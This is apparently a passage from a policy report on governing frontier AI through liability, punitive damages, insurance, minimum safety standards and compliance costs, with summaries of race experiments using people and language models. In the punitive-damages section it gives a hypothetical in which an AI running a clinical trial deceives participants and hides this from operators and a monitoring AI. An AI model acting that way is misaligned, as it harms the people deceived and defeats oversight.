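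Under liability, the developer chooses the safeguard. If it finds a method that prevents the same accidents for 6 instead of 10, it can switch and keep the difference, whereas a mandate might require it to keep paying for the old one. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that the main problem with frontier AI is that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost, and that liability addresses this directly. He was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law, under which people sue over injuries, should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrived.

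Liability deals with only part of the free-riding. In the example, a careless developer also costs its rival 15 in lost trust and 20 in lost business, and the rival usually can't sue for either. Weil describes a case in which Meta releases an open model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and get closer to the frontier, and OpenAI hurries in response and releases something harmful. No court would make Meta pay for the resulting harm. Weil also accepts that safety research is a public good and may need prizes or subsidies.

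Supporters think liability is easier on new companies, because a start-up whose product hurts nobody owes no damages but would still have to pay for a compulsory audit. Erickson hints in a Townhall column that this is why Anthropic asks for audits and says nothing about product liability. But lawsuits also have fixed costs, and a start-up can run out of money while defending a case it would have won. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that court errors make litigation unpredictable, which discourages companies from entering a market.

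### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for the harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay even if it was careful. American law already applies strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, cites blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and wants courts to treat frontier AI in much the same way.

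According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), American product liability has drifted from strict liability toward negligence for faulty designs and warnings. The victim must show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. That is hard to show for a neural network, because even its developer may not know which change would have prevented the accident. *Law Proofing the Future* considers strict liability, like the rule for manufacturing defects, a workable alternative for AI.

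Weil prefers strict liability partly because it would encourage safety research. A court that judges negligence will ask whether the developer followed well-established practices. Those practices may leave much of the risk in place, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. A strictly liable developer must pay for the harm it causes even if it followed them, so it gains by inventing better ones. It also has a reason to delay a release if even its best safeguards leave too much risk.

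Critics usually object that strict liability would discourage useful products, because developers would pay for all the harm they cause but collect only part of the benefit. Weil would rather subsidise the benefits directly than excuse developers from paying for harm.

### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two approaches on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company that causes harm can pay for it, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

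Liability mostly draws on better information about risk than rules set in advance do. Developers understand their models better than a regulator does, and the regulator has to guess at the risks before anything has gone wrong. A jury decides after a failure, which gives it some evidence of how dangerous the system was. But under liability, a developer's precautions depend on its own estimate of the risk. If the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a developer believes it is 0.01%, it will act as if its expected damages were a hundred times smaller than they are.

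The chance that a company will escape a lawsuit for harm it causes is a reason to favour regulation. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes that companies selling AI legal advice often limit their liability by contract. Their customers also turned to AI because they lacked the money and expertise that a lawsuit requires. Harm from a frontier model may be even harder to attribute to its developer, especially if an anonymous user misused the model.

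Suppose a victim suffers harm of 100 and has a 25% chance of proving who caused it. The developer then expects to pay only 25. A court could make up the difference by awarding 400 when victims win, but it would have to know how many other claims had failed. And some harm, such as Weil's example of election interference, never leads to a successful claim.

Running costs could favour either approach. Liability looks cheaper if accidents are rare, because courts spend money only after somebody has suffered harm, while a regulator also has to check models that never hurt anyone. But lawsuits are expensive, and older American estimates put the legal and administrative costs at a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. There are also few frontier developers to inspect, so a regulator's costs would be small compared with the possible damage.

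Shavell concluded that liability suits the risks of a typical tort, but that the law should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. Frontier AI creates both kinds of risk. Bad advice that costs one customer some money is a typical tort. A model that could help somebody start an epidemic is more like a plant full of toxic chemicals, mainly because of the last of Shavell's factors, the ability to pay.

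### When the developer can't pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society should be willing to spend up to $1 billion to remove the risk. But a developer worth $2 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $20 million.

| What the developer is worth | Most it could pay | Expected payment | Share of the expected harm |
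|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2 billion | $20 million | 2% |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $200 million | 20% |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion | 100% |

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and halves the risk. The largest developer in the table would buy it, because its expected payment would fall by $500 million. The smallest would skip it, because its expected payment would fall by only $10 million. Liability gives the weakest incentive to small followers, the companies that often worry supporters of a mandate. It burdens them less than regulation does, partly because others would bear most of the loss.

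The table probably overstates how much the larger companies could pay. A developer's market value depends on future profits, and much of it could disappear after a disaster, before victims had collected anything. Smaller accidents are less of a problem. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far. For the worst cases, Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is more than any AI company could pay. Weil himself says in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate.

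Negligence can work better than strict liability when a developer is short of money. Suppose the safeguard costs only $15 million. Under strict liability, the $2 billion company still won't buy it, because halving the risk saves it only $10 million. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so if courts treat this safeguard as reasonable care, the company would buy it to eliminate its entire $20 million expected liability. This advantage counts against Weil's argument for strict liability, but it disappears if courts can't tell what reasonable care is or if the safeguard costs more than $20 million.

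### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Weil's main answer is to charge developers for catastrophes before they happen. He would award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a huge one.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its operators and from another AI meant to monitor it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. It therefore awards each participant another $20 million in punitive damages.

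According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, punitive damages should make developers expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. An award of $2 billion does that only if every such deployment leads to a revealing failure and a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the award would have to be $20 billion. But even $2 billion would take everything the small developer in the table has, so punitive damages work best against rich companies.

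Weil admits that American courts would have to change their approach. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are wary of awards many times the victims' losses, whereas his would be 200 times those losses. The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. He replies that any regulator has to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and with less information.

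A harder problem is that small failures may not come before a catastrophe. If developers expect few small failures, the threat of punitive damages means little. Developers might also learn to prevent the small failures without doing much about the catastrophic risk. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this could happen and says the damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is tied to the large risk. Otherwise a developer could look careful and gain the public's trust by removing the warning signs.

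Weil would require developers that couldn't pay damages to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. An insurer that covered the whole $100 billion at cost would charge the small developer $1 billion if the risk of disaster were 1%, and $10 million if the developer cut it to 0.01%. The premium restores the incentive to reduce risk that the judgment-proof problem had removed, and the developer pays it before any disaster.

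Compulsory insurance works only if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones, because charging both the same would bring back free-riding. It could even make things worse, since a fully insured developer has less of its own money at stake. Some American jurisdictions also don't allow insurance against punitive damages, so Weil's plan to combine the two might need a change in the law.

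Compulsory insurance could also keep newcomers out. A developer couldn't deploy its model unless it found an affordable policy or persuaded its investors to put up enough money instead. Weil acknowledges that this requirement is a bit of a hybrid between liability and regulation. An insurer can make money by accepting a good newcomer, unlike an agency that decides who may compete. But a start-up would still need approval from an insurer or investors, which a rich company could avoid by insuring itself.

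A cap on liability would make insurance easier to buy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. American nuclear law has had a cap since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires operators to insure up to a limit and leaves the public to bear much of the risk above it. Weil rejects this model for AI because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe and nobody knows how to do that for an arbitrarily capable AI. A cap also has the same effect as a developer's inability to pay for all the damage, since the developer gains nothing by making a disaster smaller if the damage would still exceed the limit.

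### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposed in 2025 that when a frontier developer can't pay in full for harm it is liable for, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. He based the idea on state guaranty associations, through which American insurance companies cover the claims of an insurer that has failed. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from factors such as computing power and revenue. Victims would have more money to draw on, and developers would have a reason to monitor each other and share safety methods.

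Suppose the developer worth $2 billion causes the $100 billion disaster, and four rivals split the remaining $98 billion equally. Each owes $24.5 billion. If the chance of disaster is 1%, each rival's expected cost is $245 million, so it has good reason to care what the small developer does.

But the rivals could free-ride on each other's monitoring. Suppose a thorough inspection would cost $200 million and halve the risk. It would save the four rivals $490 million together, but only $122.5 million each, so none would pay for it alone. If they split the cost, each would pay $50 million to save $122.5 million. Friedman expects arrangements of this kind, and notes that many of the largest American law firms insure each other through mutual companies even though they compete for clients. AI developers would need to ensure that a joint inspection scheme didn't break antitrust law.

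The small developer's own incentive doesn't change, because it still can't lose more than $2 billion. Any improvement depends on what its rivals can make it do. If the law let rivals inspect it or demand changes, they could use that power to slow it down and say, perhaps truthfully, that they were protecting themselves. Giving this power to an independent body would be safer for newcomers.

A formula based on computing power and revenue would set each developer's share by its size, regardless of how careful it is, so a developer that added an expensive safeguard would still owe the same share. A small newcomer would at least owe little toward a leader's catastrophe. To reward care, the formula would need some measure of how well a developer controls its risks, and regulators and insurers also find that information hard to get.

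### The law as it stands

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that a company's fault had caused their harm. In February 2025 it said it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of fault. The victim must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect once the victim has shown that one is likely.

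The directive leaves large gaps. It compensates people, not companies, so Hugging Face couldn't have used it to recover its losses from a break-in like the one in July. In most cases a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence could help AI developers, whose models often behave in ways that nobody predicted.

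*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability as the current default for governing frontier AI in the United States, with the details left to courts or legislatures. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI's chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide the case. The harm was easier to trace than it would be in most catastrophes, because the case involved one victim and a known app.

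Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability in California by arguing that the system acted autonomously. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers who publish certain technical information from some lawsuits over tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers.

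The RISE Act would create a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets a set standard. California's SB 813 began with one too. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the April 2025 version offered certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage unless they had caused the harm through intentional misconduct. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

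The version that Governor Newsom signed is much weaker. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit performed to the required standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer can present the audit in court, but the victim can still win. Failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a developer liable. The state has until January 2028 to set the criteria for the most qualified auditors, so the provision may make little difference before then.

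### Using rules and lawsuits together

Regulation and liability fail for different reasons. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that regulators know too little about the risk, and that companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Under those assumptions, using both is generally better than using either alone. A mandate can require the basic safeguards that a developer unable to pay damages would skip, and liability can give richer developers a reason to do more.

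This works less well if compliance gives complete protection in court. A developer that has met the standard then gains little by going further, and a company that had lobbied for a weak standard would also have secured immunity for itself. The danger is greatest under a law like SB 53, where each developer writes its own safety framework. If following that framework were a full defence, each developer could decide what it had to do to avoid liability.

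Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue, reasonably, that if courts make mistakes and an activity benefits society more than it benefits the company, meeting a safety standard should sometimes rule out liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. This protection would help a careful start-up that couldn't survive a mistaken verdict. But it depends on a standard that separates safe companies from dangerous ones, and frontier AI doesn't have a reliable one yet. SB 813's approach suits that situation better, because a court can give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one.

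A liability system would still need competent auditors. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the current system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They were opposing a bill on auditors, but the shortage is a real problem for anyone who wants juries to rely on audits.

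Breaking a rule can also be evidence against a developer. Under the EU's new directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If courts decide that the AI Act's duties count as such requirements, a developer that skipped a compulsory test could face a fine as well as claims from everyone its model injured.

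Disclosure rules could help by making harm easier to trace. In the earlier example, a victim with a 25% chance of proving the case could recover, on average, only 25 of a loss of 100. If incident reports and records of a model's activity raised that chance to 75%, the developer's expected payment would triple without any increase in damages. But victims must be able to obtain those records. California exempts SB 53's incident reports from its public records law, so a victim may not learn that a report exists. Illinois will require large developers to publish summaries of their annual audits. The full audit reports must describe any material departure from the law, which would give a plaintiff's lawyer a useful starting point.

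## What models and experiments say about whether a floor changes behaviour

Supporters of a floor predict that developers who would otherwise skip safeguards will use them once the law binds their rivals too. The earlier two-developer example built that prediction into its invented numbers. Economists have developed richer models, in which companies choose how safe to be, what to charge and when to release. Two papers from 2026 report experiments in which people and language models played a simplified AI race.

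### What a minimum standard does to the safer company

Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) studied markets where buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones. Suppose half the sellers are careful and offer a service worth 100 that costs them 75. The other half are careless and offer a service worth 40 that costs them 20. Buyers will pay at most the average value, 70, so the careful sellers leave. A standard that shuts out the careless sellers brings the careful ones back, and each sale then creates a gain of 25 instead of 20. The improvement is small because buyers also lose a cheap service that was worth having. Leland thought an industry allowed to set its own standard would be more likely to set it too high than too low.

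Uri Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, assumed that buyers can see quality. Two firms first choose how good their products will be, then compete on price. They choose different levels of quality, because two identical products would start a price war. If *h* is the leader's quality and *l* is the follower's, then in a simple version of this model

leader's price = 2*h*(*h* − *l*) ÷ (4*h* − *l*)

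The price falls to zero as the follower catches up with the leader. A standard that forces the follower to improve therefore reduces the leader's profit, because the leader has to cut its price and may also spend more on quality to stay ahead.

The table shows one case, in which each firm's spending rises with the square of its quality. The leader's quality, price and profit without a standard are all set to 100.

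| Minimum standard | Leader's quality | Follower's quality | Leader's price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 19 | 100 | 100 | 6.2 |
| 25 | 101 | 25 | 95 | 90 | 5.6 |
| Just under 38 | 104 | 38 | 86 | 65 | about 0 |
| Just over 38 | 99 | (leaves) | 116 | 128 | (leaves) |

In this model, a moderate standard makes the follower safer and costs the leader a tenth of its profit. A standard of just over 38 drives the follower out, and the leader then earns more than it did with no standard. A leader that cared only about profit would oppose the first and lobby for the second. So when a leader supports a rule that its followers can easily afford, the model gives no reason to suspect it of protecting its market. Support for a much stricter rule is harder to interpret, because a leader might want it for safety or for the monopoly.

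This seems to contradict Salop and Scheffman, in whose model a dominant firm can gain from a costly rule even if its rivals survive. But their rule raises rivals' costs per unit, while Ronnen's makes the follower's product a better substitute for the leader's. Which model fits AI depends partly on whether customers value the safeguard. They probably value fewer false answers, but few would pay extra for a model that refuses to help other people make a biological weapon, so requiring that safeguard wouldn't make a follower's product much more attractive.

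Later economists changed Ronnen's assumptions. In *Duopoly and Quality Standards*, Crampes and Hollander (1995) assumed that higher quality raises the cost of each unit, as running a filter on every query would. A mild standard still hurt the leader and helped the follower, but customers didn't always gain. In *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, Valletti (2000) assumed that firms compete on how much they supply instead of on price. That assumption may fit AI companies whose sales are limited by the computing power they have bought. Under it, even a mild standard lowered total welfare. Neither model includes harm to outsiders, which is the main reason for regulating frontier AI.

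### When a weak standard lowers safety

A frontier model often reaches customers through another company, which might adapt it for hospitals or law firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist of this kind. The two first agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then does some safety work, and the specialist can add more. Customers pay more for a safer product. The law may set a minimum level of safety for either company, and both must comply or abandon the product.

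In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety, the two companies split it equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, because adding more would raise its cost by more than its half of the extra revenue. Safety reaches 0.5, and each company keeps 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4. The rule lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.4, because the developer can now do no safety work and rely on the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. The developer then collects 0.2, which is more than 0.1875. The specialist is left with only 0.04, but that is more than it would get by giving up.

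When the specialist can afford to do all the work, the rule backfires if

*share* × (*B* − *F*) < *C*

where *share* is the developer's part of the revenue, *B* is the level of safety without a rule, *F* is a floor below *B*, and *C* is what the developer was spending on safety. In words, the developer stops if it saves more on safety work than it loses in revenue from a less safe product. Here it loses 0.05 and saves 0.0625. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, while a floor below 0.375 changes nothing.

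Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this type in which both companies get a share of the revenue has some floor that backfires. In their example, the law sets a floor of 0.49, and the two companies then bargain over how to split the revenue. The developer gets about 88% of it, the specialist makes no profit, and safety falls to 0.49.

A rule that binds both companies can do much better, such as one that requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to bring the product to 1.

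| Rule | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer keeps | Specialist keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the law, safety doubles and both companies make more money. A promise alone wouldn't achieve this, because if the developer did its part first, the specialist would add only 0.25 and keep 0.3125 instead of 0.25, leaving the developer with 0.125. The law acts as a commitment device, which stops a company from breaking a promise it would like to be able to make. So companies could sincerely ask for regulation here too, even though they aren't competitors.

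The model has only one general-purpose developer, so it can't show whether a floor makes followers behave more like leaders. It is more relevant to which companies a law should cover. SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act both put their duties on AI developers, where this kind of backfiring doesn't arise. It would become a danger if those duties moved to the businesses that use the AI models, and some of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared the industry would seek that shift. The result also depends on safety bringing in revenue. Otherwise, neither company would do any safety work without a rule, so a weak rule couldn't reduce it.

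### Standards, waiting periods and promises in a race to release

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, looks at when developers release their models. The paper is a preprint labelled "preliminary and incomplete", and it has not passed peer review. Two firms develop models that get better and safer with time. The first to release takes a share *a* of the market, more than half, and the other gets the rest. A firm gives up waiting when

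*a* × (value of releasing now) = (1 − *a*) × (best value from releasing later)

In Qi's numerical example, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. A firm with no rival would release at time 2.40, when its model had reached 91% of its potential quality. Competition brings the release forward to 0.38, when quality is 32%. The best time for society is 2.64, which is later than even a firm with no rival would choose, because firms ignore the harm that unfinished models do to others.

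In the model, a minimum standard can fix this completely. If the law bans release until quality reaches about 93%, neither firm can gain by hurrying, and both release at time 2.64. A lower standard would still help. Qi also considers charging each firm for the harm its model is expected to cause, much as a perfect liability system would. The charge moves release to time 0.78 and closes only 54% of the welfare gap, because the firms still want to beat each other to market. These results support using rules and liability together, but they assume a regulator that can measure quality and knows how much is enough.

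The preprint is less convincing about how the race plays out. Qi writes that both firms release at 0.38, but calculates that date by assuming that one of them waits until 2.40. If both released at 0.38, each would get half the market and earn about 0.15, less than the 0.21 it would have earned by waiting. So the example probably exaggerates how many unfinished models the race would produce. The result for the minimum standard doesn't have this problem.

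Qi claims that compulsory waiting periods make models worse. If a firm must stop improving its model when it applies for review, Qi argues, it will apply earlier to keep its place in the race, and a wait of half the original development time would cut quality from 32% to 17%. But this doesn't follow from Qi's formula for profits. A wait of the same length for everyone reduces all payoffs by the same proportion, whether a firm applies early or late, so firms have no new reason to apply earlier. The models would come out later, with the same quality. Qi accepts that a delay could help if developers could keep improving their models during it, so a law that requires a waiting period should let them fix what the testers find.

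In this example, voluntary promises do almost as well as the best standard, provided rivals can see and punish a breach. Both firms would then wait until 2.40 and earn more than they do in the race. If nobody can enforce the promises, both firms ignore them. Qi's proof assumes that a firm with a credible promise can't release early, so it doesn't address the harder problem of making the promise credible. SB 53 could make promises only partly credible, because its fines are small and developers can rewrite their frameworks.

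### People playing an AI race

These models assume that companies calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. From the fifth round onward, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

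Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. The players also earned money in each round:

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 units, worth £2, and the prize was split if there was a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

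Participants made the unsafe choice about 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but neither prediction held. They added the 10% version later and ran the three versions on different dates. South Africans made up 69% of the analysed participants in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version, so the eight-point gap may partly reflect who took part. The gap wasn't statistically significant in the analysis that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

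The game doesn't show that heavy penalties fail, because occasional recklessness was very profitable even though constant recklessness was severely punished. In a nine-round race against a rival that always chose safe development, a player needed only one unsafe choice to win the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that one choice carried a 10% chance of a setback. The player could expect about 99 units, compared with 59 if both had stayed safe throughout. A player that was unsafe in every round could expect only 12. A fine for each skipped safeguard would create different incentives.

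The rival's last move was the best predictor of what a participant did next. Among participants who had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival's last choice had been unsafe. This fits the argument that carelessness spreads through competition, although the researchers caution that they did not establish cause and effect.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by 34% in one analysis and 27% in another. Only the first result was statistically significant, and barely (p = 0.048). When the participant had just chosen unsafely and the rival safely, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so somebody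 needs to repeat the experiment with the "falling behind" prediction fixed beforehand.

### Language models playing the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the two-player game to seven language models. They recorded 60 sequences of play from each and compared them with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, humans chose unsafe development 56% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano was close at 54%. GPT-5-nano (17%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%) chose it less often, while the three Gemini models chose it more often (73% to 83%).

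The models also responded to different things. Claude Sonnet 5 reacted mostly to the rival's last move, as people did. The size of the lead mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk mattered most for two of the Gemini models. So the replication doesn't confirm that falling behind generally makes players reckless.

Small changes to the prompt could reverse the pattern. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt included a sentence saying that the company's executive had a strong appetite for risk, the rates were 50% when it was last and 63% when it was leading.

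A model can also play the game without understanding it. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model that wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. These results are a good reason not to treat language models as stand-ins for company executives, though they don't show how well the larger models understood the game.

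### How real laboratories differ

Neither experiment included a safety rule, so they can't show whether a floor would have changed anyone's choices. They also left out harm to the public, since an unsafe choice could wipe out only the player's own earnings. A useful follow-up would require some pairs to play a minimum number of safe rounds, with a chance of inspection and a fine, and leave other pairs unregulated.

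The theoretical models include rules, but they mostly assume that companies obey them. They also treat safety as a single number that a regulator can measure. A real developer could do well on the tests a law requires while neglecting a risk that nobody has written a test for. It might also lobby to change the rule, which no company in these models can do.

The decision-makers also face different pressures. Participants in the human experiment had two minutes to decide and a few pounds at stake, whereas a laboratory's release decision can involve safety staff who may resign, directors who worry about lawsuits and investors who want revenue. Some of these people push for caution and others for speed, so the experiment could be wrong in either direction.

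Participants also saw exactly what their rival had done in the previous round. AI companies usually have to guess whether a competitor has cut its testing short, and they may assume the worst. Disclosure rules would make the real race more like the experiment in this respect. If companies copy each other as the participants did, disclosure could spread whichever approach most of them already take, whether careful or careless.

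## Who bears the cost of compliance, and what exemptions do

Minimum safety standards could make developers more careful and still cost small ones far more than large ones. The R Street Institute expects rules shaped by industry to burden smaller firms and newcomers disproportionately, but it gives no figures. Whether that applies to frontier AI depends on what the legal duties cost and which developers are exempt.

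### What compliance might cost

Estimates are scarce. Most concern drafts that legislators later changed, and each counts something different.

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) estimated what SB 53 would cost the state, but not what it would cost developers. The state's Justice Department expected to need $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and some consultants. The committee analyzed a version of the bill that required annual outside audits from 2030. The final law does not require these audits, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that it also omits the pre-training safety procedures and full shutdown capability that SB 1047, the stricter bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required.

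The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has published an estimate for New York's RAISE Act. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several AI chatbots to read the bill and guess how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The version he used required regular outside audits. New York later rewrote the bill along the lines of SB 53, so complying with the law that takes effect in January should take less work. Even 2,810 hours at $395 an hour, an expensive contractor's rate, would cost about $1.1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

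In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies training models with more than 10^26 operations report to it every quarter. Its Federal Register notice (2024) estimated that the rule would cover between zero and 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides by 15 to get 333 hours per company, but if the rule had covered only five, the average would have been 1,000. Three industry groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart also asked chatbots for estimates, and ChatGPT guessed 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. He concludes that official figures are probably too optimistic. That may be right, but ChatGPT's guess was below the official average, and Claude's was four times ChatGPT's.

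In the EU, the most detailed estimate predates the Code of Practice. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced Article 28b, the European Parliament's proposed rules for general-purpose models, which it considered the strictest version then under negotiation. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, an external evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. Adding up its components gives these totals:

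| Training compute | Compliance cost per model | Investment per model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €0.82 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €0.98 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

The investment grows 33-fold from the top row to the bottom, while the compliance cost less than doubles. The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, called these costs negligible. Critics could use the same table to show that compliance takes up about 19 times as large a share of investment for the smallest project as for the largest. Both are right, because a burden can be very unequal and still be too small to put anyone out of business.

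Two of the assumptions favour The Future Society's conclusion. It counted the full price of the chips as an investment in one model, although a developer can rent chips or reuse them. A follower that rented chips and spent €20 million in total on a 10^25 model would spend nearly 5% of its budget on compliance, not 0.42%. The Future Society also assumed that every affected company already had a red-teaming system, and counted only the additional work. A follower that had been skipping its tests would have to pay for those too.

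*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) both repeat much higher estimates, that complying with the AI Act could raise the cost of an AI system by up to 17% or cost as much as €400,000. The 17% figure dates from 2021, before the Act had any rules for general-purpose models. Both figures concern AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and don't measure the cost of complying with Article 55 or the Code.

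Outside audits would probably cost more than the paperwork. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that a basic audit lasting several weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A deeper audit, based on direct evidence instead of the company's statements, would cost $1 million or more. Continuous access to everything the company does could cost several million dollars a year, but the paper describes this as very difficult today. It recommends the basic audit as a minimum for frontier AI and, before long, the deeper audit for the most advanced developers.

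AVERI, the non-profit institute behind these estimates, campaigns for independent audits. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), its funders include the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former employees of frontier AI companies. Supporters of audits have some reason to make them look affordable, and opponents of regulation have some reason to make them look expensive, so the agreement between the chatbots' figures and AVERI's, at roughly a million dollars, is notable.

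But these estimates cover only testing, documenting and reporting. They leave out the most expensive things a law might require, which are protecting the model's weights from a capable thief, running filters on every query, and delaying the model's release. Suppose a new model would raise a developer's annual revenue by a fifth. A four-week delay would then cost about 1.5% of a year's revenue, or $7.7 million for a company that takes in $500 million. That is several times the combined cost of the paperwork and an audit. Delay affects small and large companies more equally, however, because a company with $10 billion in revenue would also lose 1.5%, or $154 million.

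### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

If compliance costs every company a fixed $10 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue from a company with annual revenue of $10 billion and 20% from one with $50 million. An exemption for companies with revenue of $500 million or less would spare the smaller company this cost.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue without an exemption | Share with the exemption |
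|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Just over $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |

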